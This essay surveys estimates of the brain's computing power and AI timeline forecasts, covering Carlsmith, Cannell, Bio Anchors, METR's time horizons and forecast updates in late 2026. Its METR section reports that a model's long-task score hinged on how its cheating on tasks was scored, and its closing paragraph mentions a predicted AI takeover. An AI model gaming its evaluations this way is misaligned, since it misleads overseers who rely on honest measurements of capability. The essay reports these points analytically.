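The low estimate uses the same 10% figure as Cannell's claim about vision neurons. Its tenfold allowance for extra computing power roughly covers the difference between the 150,000 numbers in a typical network's input and the million fibres of the optic nerve. The hundredfold allowance is based on a larger network that performs better on ObjectNet's unusual photographs. Carlsmith admits pulling the last figure, 1,000, "out of thin air".

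Carlsmith calls the numbers in this calculation "very made-up" and doubts that the share of the visual cortex's work has a definite value. To illustrate the problem, Carlsmith asks "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" A wheelbarrow moves loads in a different way rather than doing a small part of what legs do, so there may be no correct fraction, and we can't assume that the answer is at least a millionth.

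Evidence about V1 shows why the share is hard to estimate. In mice, V1 activity reflects the animal's movements and where it thinks it is in a maze, as well as what it sees. Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 neurons in monkeys' V1. The picture accounted for more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of them, and in that half it accounted for 28% on average. A network trained to recognise objects captured about half of this, so it explained about 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5, or 7%, of all the variation. This figure could serve as an estimate of the share of V1's work that the network does, though predicting a region's activity is different from doing its job.

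The estimate also depends on the task. Suppose a person needs a minute and a tenth of the brain to multiply two long numbers. A computer can do it in one operation, so matching human speed takes only a sixtieth of a FLOP/s. The formula would then put the whole brain at a sixth of a FLOP/s, which is absurd. Carlsmith thinks that recognising objects is a better test because brains evolved to do it. But results can also differ greatly between visual tasks. EfficientDet-D7, a network that finds and outlines several objects in a picture, uses about 300 times as many operations per image as EfficientNet-B2.

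Carlsmith therefore gives more weight to estimates that start from synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and Carlsmith thinks each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks would also cover the way neurons combine signals and learn. This calculation also relies on guesses, such as how much detail a model of a synapse needs, but it doesn't require knowing what the visual cortex does or how much of that an image classifier can do.

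The range from the visual cortex, 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷, is nearly the same. This agreement isn't impressive, because no one has measured the fractions. Carlsmith takes the estimates from vision only as weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ isn't much too low. Getting well above 10¹⁷ would mean assuming that EfficientNet-B2 needs a thousand times more computing power to match people and would still cover only about 1% of V1.

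Taking all the methods together, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, and gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Six years later, researchers still use similar figures. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, give or take a factor of ten, and says the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer".

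### The forum calculation

*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* applies the method in its simplest form. It compares V1 with CoAtNet-7, an image classifier with 2.5 billion adjustable weights that uses 2.6 × 10¹² operations per image. The post gives V1 280 million neurons out of the brain's 86 billion, so the brain is about 307 times larger. At ten images a second:

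(86 × 10⁹ / 280 × 10⁶) × 2.6 × 10¹² × 10 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

The post also estimates the computing power needed for learning. Training CoAtNet-7 took 2 × 10²³ operations. The writer multiplies this by 307 and spreads the result over the 18 years it takes a person to grow up. Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds, so the calculation should be:

307 × 2 × 10²³ / (5.7 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The post gives 5 × 10¹⁶, about half as much. That would be correct if training had taken 10²³ operations, so the writer may have dropped the 2. The mistake is small compared with the other uncertainties.

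A much bigger problem is that the formula leaves out s, which is only right if CoAtNet-7 does everything V1 does. The writer had collected most of the figures before realising that it doesn't, since the visual cortex does much more than classify still pictures. The writer then tried hearing instead, but those figures were harder to find. Speech recognition hadn't reached the human level either, because people can follow one voice among many at a party and programs could not. Drexler had treated speech transcription as a task on which a machine already matched people, but that meant transcribing a recording rather than listening in a noisy room.

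V1 is also an odd region to compare with an image classifier, since it is only the first stage of the ventral stream. The writer chose V1 to be cautious, and comparing the network with such a small region raises the estimate, but assuming the network does everything V1 does lowers it. These errors partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one input to the forum calculation and keeps the others fixed, to show how much each assumption matters.

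| Change | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| V1 has 550 million neurons | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| V1 has 3 billion neurons | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| V1 is 1% of the brain, measured by volume | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| The network does 10% of V1's work | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| The network does 1% of V1's work | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| EfficientNet-B2 replaces CoAtNet-7 | 3 × 10¹² |

*Mammals Achieve Common Neural Coverage of Visual Scenes Using Distinct Sampling Behaviors* gives human V1 a surface area of 1,470 square millimetres, a depth of 2.5 millimetres and 150,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, which together produce the figure of 550 million neurons. Three billion is the top of Carlsmith's range. Better anatomy would settle this disagreement, which changes the result only about tenfold.

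Anatomy can't settle whether counting neurons is the right way to estimate computing power. According to *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, a study of chimpanzees, neurons in V1 are smaller and more densely packed than elsewhere in the cortex, and smaller neurons tend to have fewer synapses. Counting neurons could therefore overstate V1's share of the cortex's computing power. But it could also understate V1's share of the whole brain's computing power, because most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those have few synapses too.

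The choice of network changes the result far more than the neuron count does. EfficientNet-B2 and CoAtNet-7 both classify photographs, and the people who chose them thought they did it about as well as a person, yet CoAtNet-7 uses 2,600 times as many operations per second. The designers of EfficientNet-B2 wanted to minimize arithmetic, while the forum writer was looking for a state-of-the-art network. A more efficient image classifier lowers the estimate without changing the brain's computing power. The lower estimate shows that one task can be done with less computation, but this applies to the brain's other tasks only if the same improvements work for them.

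The share of V1's work that the network does is the hardest input to pin down, because nothing rules out a very small value. Each time it falls by a factor of ten, the estimate for the brain rises by a factor of ten. Choosing a larger region doesn't avoid the problem. If the network does all the work of V1, which has 0.33% of the brain's neurons, it does only a tenth of the work of a region ten times as large, so the product s × r is the same. That product is the share of the whole brain's work that the network does. The functional method needs it as an input, so it can't be used to work out that share.

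Errors in the inputs also multiply. If M, s and r could each be ten times too high or too low, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 either way. If the errors are independent, this worst case is unlikely, and a typical error of a factor of ten in each input gives a typical error of a factor of 10^√3, or about 54, in the result. A person's errors may not be independent, however, since someone impressed by image classifiers will tend to overestimate how much the classifiers do and underestimate what it would take to fix their faults.

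### Comparing the estimates with hardware in 2026

NVIDIA lists its Rubin chip, on sale in 2026, at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, a common precision for neural networks. That is four times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, and 40 times Moravec's estimate if one of his calculations counts as one FLOP. Two chips would match the 8 × 10¹⁵ of the forum calculation. A rack of 72 chips reaches 2.9 × 10¹⁷, almost the top of Carlsmith's range from the visual cortex. NVIDIA also describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 chips, which would reach 1.6 × 10²⁰, slightly more than the highest estimate from the retina.

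These are maximum speeds, and they depend heavily on precision. The same chip does 3.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers and up to 5 × 10¹⁶ with 4-bit numbers, if the program can skip many of the zeros. Neurons have no specified number of bits, so it isn't obvious which speed to compare with the brain.

Memory could also be a limit. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. The Rubin chip has 0.288 terabytes of fast memory, about 350 times less. A full rack has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory and up to 54 terabytes of slower memory attached to its ordinary processors, which together are still less than Moravec's figure. Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory and communication are not bottlenecks, so a chip that exceeds 10¹⁵ FLOP/s might still be unable to do a brain's work.

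Copying a brain in detail would take far more computing power. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s for the levels of detail that participants in one workshop thought most plausible. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ and calls the requirements "radically uncertain". These figures are compatible with Drexler's, since a machine could do what the brain does without reproducing how its cells work.

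A sound estimate of the brain's computing power would show how much is enough, but not how much is necessary. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, illustrates this with someone who wants to build a bridge across a river that already has one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, no single number of bricks equals it, though one can still ask how many bricks would do the same job.

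Enough computing power does not produce human-level AI without the right program. By 2020 a V100 chip, which cost about $10,000, could do up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, roughly the power that Moravec thought would match a human brain. Nobody had a program that could give such a chip the full range of human abilities. Perhaps 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is too little, or perhaps it is enough and only the right program was missing. The functional method can't distinguish between these explanations, because it estimates only the computing power needed to run a program that someone already has.

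If Drexler is right, a lack of computing power won't hold back whoever first develops software with broad human-level abilities. They could run it on affordable machines at greater than human speed, so its effects could spread quickly. His conclusion is still a useful reason to expect fast change once the software exists, but it doesn't help predict when that will be.

Moravec answered the problem of software by arguing that AI programs tend to improve at the same pace as the computers researchers can get, because faster machines can learn things that people would otherwise have to program by hand. One of his examples was programs that read printed text, which relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters in the late 1980s but learned unusual typefaces from examples on computers ten times faster. Deep learning has since supported his point on a much larger scale. But learning takes far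 more computation than running the finished program. In Carlsmith's example, ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify an image but took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train.

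## How much success at vision should change a forecast of human-level AI

Because training takes so much more computation than running a finished network, Cannell's 2022 forecast compares brains and networks by how much they use while learning. The formula is:

P = C × T

Here C is the number of operations in each learning step and T is the number of steps. A brain's training lasts until maturity. For a human, Cannell assumes the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ operations a second for 30 years, or roughly 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁵ operations. According to the theory, P largely determines how capable a system becomes, provided its design is flexible and efficient.

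| System | Training operations |
|---|---|
| Roundworm brain | 10¹¹ |
| Honey bee brain | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard brain | 10¹⁹ |
| Owl monkey's visual cortex | 10²¹ |
| CLIP | 10²¹ |
| Cat brain | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven brain | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT, which plays Minecraft | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human brain | 10²⁵ |

Cannell conceded that the networks that passed the human score on ImageNet around 2015 had learned brittle features, still made simple mistakes and did worse than people on broader tests. The case for parity in vision therefore relied on CLIP, which had gone through its 400 million training images 32 times, at about 10¹¹ operations per image. Cannell ranked CLIP somewhere between the visual cortex of an owl monkey and that of a human. An owl monkey's brain has about 1% of the capacity of a human's and matures ten times faster, and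 its visual cortex makes up about a tenth of the brain, so training that cortex takes about 10,000 times less computation than training a whole human brain.

By the same method, a tenth of the human brain comes to 10²⁴ operations, 1,000 times as many as CLIP used. If CLIP had matched human vision, it would have used only a thousandth of the computation the theory predicts. The ranking fits the theory only if CLIP's vision was much closer to the monkey's than to a human's.

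Cannell then extended the trend in training computation and found that AI should become about as capable as people between 2026 and 2032. Cannell gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. Cannell thought each training run of 10²⁵ operations had only a small chance of producing AGI, but that many groups would soon be able to afford one. New algorithms might be needed too, though Cannell thought the cost of testing ideas held back progress more than a lack of ideas did.

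The argument depends heavily on the proviso about design. The computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which Cannell includes in his own table, performed about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 5,000 times the figure for a human brain, but learned nothing.

### What readers objected to

Several readers doubted the ranking of capabilities. Cannell had imagined a committee of experts ranking brains and networks, but no such committee existed, and informed people disagreed widely. One reader thought Gato, a DeepMind model trained on many different tasks, was less capable than a typical lizard, while Cannell would have put it closer to a raven. In the table, a raven has 2,000 times the training computation of a lizard, so a theory tested against judgements that differ this much is hard to refute.

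Cannell also placed VPT somewhere between a cat and a raven. Another reader objected that cats have a limited version of people's general intelligence, since a patient trainer can teach a cat to respond to commands, which VPT could not learn to do. Cannell replied that a cat's brain wired into Minecraft would probably never learn to make diamond tools, whereas VPT's training method might do well in a realistic simulation of a cat's life. The competition organiser who had corrected Cannell's overstatement about Minecraft doubted this, because simulations are much less varied than the world and VPT may have memorised common human strategies. Cannell answered that many house cats see little beyond one house.

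Neither side could test the thought experiment, and nobody had built the cat simulation. Another reader proposed training a network to match a cat's visual cortex in a way that allowed for an animal's flexibility, and was 80% confident that the network would not outperform the animal. Cannell replied that networks already performed as well as human visual cortex on image recognition. That reply relies on the narrow task whose relevance was in dispute.

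### Vision parity as evidence

Cannell presented the forecast as Bayesian, meaning that it favours a simple theory that fits the past. Bayes' rule can also show how much a success at vision should change someone's mind. Suppose that in 2015 a person gives a 30% chance to human-level AI arriving within 20 years. They think that networks would by now match people at sorting photographs with probability 0.9 if human-level AI is that close, and with probability 0.6 if it isn't. Once they learn that networks have done it, their belief should be:

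(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39%

The second probability is high because engineers can make progress on sorting photographs whether or not they are close to general intelligence. The task has a clear score and over a million labelled examples. How much the forecast should change depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which here is 1.5.

| Probability of parity if AI is near | If it is not | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
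|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 79% |

A broader match would justify a larger ratio. If a network could do everything the visual system does, including coping with odd angles and judging whether a cup is about to fall, that would be much more surprising if human-level AI were far off. A single learning method that worked on unrelated tasks with little adjustment would also be much more surprising in that case, and it is the kind of evidence needed to support Cannell's theory of the cortex. The ratio shrinks if the network depends on shortcuts. It also shrinks if someone picked the task after seeing which ones machines had mastered, because there would almost certainly be some such task whether human-level AI was near or far off.

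Successes in vision, speech, Atari games and Go overlap as evidence for human-level AI, because all four came from deep learning and faster chips. Someone who treats them as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would go from 30% to 68%. But the first success made the others less surprising. If the first has a ratio of 1.5 and each of the other three only 1.1, the probability rises to 46%.

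Failures are evidence too. Suppose slow progress in robotics has a probability of 0.5 if human-level AI is near and 0.8 if it isn't. Seeing slow progress would then lower the person's estimate from 39% to 29%, slightly below where they started.

All these probabilities are guesses, so the calculation can't settle what anyone should believe. It does show that parity justifies a large change in forecast only for someone who thinks parity would have been unlikely otherwise. Results on ImageNet add almost no evidence for someone forecasting in 2026, because they can look directly at how general-purpose models handle programming, mathematics and research.

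### Whether biology can supply a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objects to the whole practice of dating AI by comparing computers with brains. Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, makes the case through an imaginary conversation with Moravec in 1988. Moravec had estimated the brain at 10¹³ operations a second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, so he expected strong AI around then. Yudkowsky notes that the hardware arrived in 2008. The AI did not. (Cannell credits the same book with a forecast of about 2028, which would make it too early to call a failure.)

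Yudkowsky says the arrival date of AGI depends on three things. The first is how much computing power is available, which people can plot and extrapolate. The second is how fast knowledge of algorithms and cognition improves, which is much harder to measure. The third is how much computing power AGI would require at each level of knowledge, about which "we know almost nothing". Someone who knows only the first can't work out when there will be enough computing power for AGI.

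Yudkowsky also denies that human-level AI needs at least as much computing power as the brain. A fast processor can imitate many slow ones by doing their work in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible because some steps have to wait for others. Precise components can also imitate noisy ones more easily than the reverse. The number of operations needed to match a person therefore depends on how well the builder understands intelligence. It could be fewer than the brain uses if the builder understands enough, and even far more might not suffice if the builder understands little.

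The immediate target was Bio Anchors, a 2020 report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy. Cotra made several guesses at the computation needed to train a transformative AI, most of them based on biology, and weighted them by plausibility. One was the total computation of every animal brain in evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ operations. Cotra then estimated when anyone could afford the computation needed, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. According to *Biological Anchors*, a blog post on the dispute, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

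A defender of the report replied that Yudkowsky mostly attacked assumptions that aren't in the report, including some about how directly its estimates of computing power translate into a date. Another reader disputed Yudkowsky's claims about how inefficient biology is and argued that the brain is more relevant than he allowed, since deep learning is partly an attempt to reverse-engineer it. But this reader agreed that the report relied too heavily on scaling up existing designs.

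### What Bio Anchors got wrong

By 2026, a date in the 2050s looked much too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, finds that Cotra was nearly right about how fast spending would grow and chip prices would fall. Cotra's large error was to assume that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when according to later data, the gain was about 200%.

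Cotra's main source for that number was a study of image classifiers. Its researchers retrained six networks dating from 2012 to 2019 until each was as accurate as AlexNet. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, which means the requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed even slower progress, partly because researchers can improve a narrow task with a clear benchmark more easily than a general ability. But matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, and later research showed that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks. Treating ImageNet as typical of AI had therefore made human-level AI seem further away, whereas critics of the 2015 argument worry about making it seem too close.

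In the forecast, effective computing power, which combines hardware, spending and algorithms, grew 3.6 times a year, while the later estimate is 10.7 times. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher one. When John Crox put the newer figures into a 2023 version of the model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

According to the retrospective, Yudkowsky was partly right. The new paradigm he thought might overturn the calculation had not appeared, and progress had been smoother than he expected. But he was right that AI would probably come before the 2050s. He had argued that either deep learning would succeed sooner than the report allowed or people would find something better in the meantime.

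One reader of the retrospective suspected that social pressure had shaped Cotra's conclusion, and that a different figure for algorithmic progress would have led her to adjust other parts of the model. The retrospective's writer doubted this, because only one suitable study had been available. Either way, the episode supports part of Yudkowsky's complaint, since Cotra had acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had researched least, and it moved the forecast by more than a decade.

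### Whether progress came for the expected reasons

People who took the 2015 argument seriously were better prepared for the next decade than people who dismissed it. Cannell had predicted that general learning methods with enough computing power would spread from vision to other abilities, and in 2022 pointed to language models as confirmation. The retrospective on Bio Anchors also attributes most of the improvement since 2020 to more computation, which further supports the theory of general learning.

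The correct prediction gives much less support to the comparison with human vision. Language models learned mainly from text that people had written, and nobody needed to match the visual cortex first. General-purpose models went on to do better at mathematics than at seeing, and the most accurate image classifiers stopped becoming better models of the monkey brain. Someone could have made the same prediction in 2015 without believing that networks used fewer neurons than people or made the same mistakes.

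Two other causes fit the argument poorly. Newer algorithms made each unit of computation about three times as useful every year. Measured in doublings, this accounts for nearly half of the growth in effective computing power, which is more than one would expect if hardware were the main constraint. From 2024, models also improved partly by doing more computation before answering, whereas the defender of the sofa classifier had been impressed by how little computation a network needed.

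Reaching the brain's total computation did not bring human-level AI either. The retrospective estimates that the computation actually used for training grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-3 in 2020, the largest training runs would have reached Cannell's 10²⁵ operations in about 2023. This shows that the date when computers match a brain and the date when AI matches a person can be years apart. It doesn't refute a forecast that runs to 2032 and gave each such run only a small chance of producing human-level AI.

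### METR's time horizon

Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 still compared machines with people, but mostly used people to measure how hard a task is. The best-known example is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing.

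METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the difficulty is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. In simplified form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

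A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply an even chance on every two-hour task. The human times also come from people new to the project, who are slower than an employee who already knows the code.

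METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 197 days over the whole period it measured, and about every 131 days since 2023. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how hard it was to keep up with this trend. In January, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. At 131 days per doubling, that interval spans almost 16 months of progress.

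Newer models became even harder to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026) warned that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks.

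The choice of human baseline matters here as it did on ImageNet. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though it could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the available data couldn't rule out. The trend is therefore more robust than any single horizon value, but a forecast of when the horizon will reach a particular length needs both.

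The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks. Because both are tenfold increases, a steady doubling on the chart need not mean steady progress.

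In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements on longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker where success depends on judgement. Models designed tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training is easier when a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of mathematics and programming. Progress in those fields may not carry over to choosing a research direction, just as success with photographs may not carry over to other abilities.

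### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at first relied on the time horizon and then moved away from it. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) called it the best single piece of evidence for predicting when AI would automate programming, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They pointed out that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be. Yudkowsky had identified the same problem in Moravec's forecast, where the trend was reliable but nobody knew how far it had to go.

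Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecast sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

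Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

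They then extended the trends in several ways. Extrapolating how good AI is at choosing research directions gave the second half of 2027, while extrapolating how much staff said AI sped up their work gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to scenarios that matched the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027. Most of these methods rely on data from the same company, and some on the same estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the most important input. METR cautioned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

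The group's earlier forecasts erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November they believed the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who made the 2023 version of the Bio Anchors model, thinks METR's assessment strongly supports one conclusion people drew from it, that AI will soon automate AI research. He thinks it gives weaker support to another, that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and a shortage could slow them down later even though it hadn't yet. They may also need larger training runs to discover some algorithms.

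Other people also revised their forecasts after METR's assessment. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had come to expect superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain. They disagree partly about how much the speed-up at one laboratory will hasten full automation. Someone who expects a shortage of computing power to limit experiments, or expects judgement to improve much more slowly than programming, could accept METR's estimate of the current pace and still expect full automation to take much longer.
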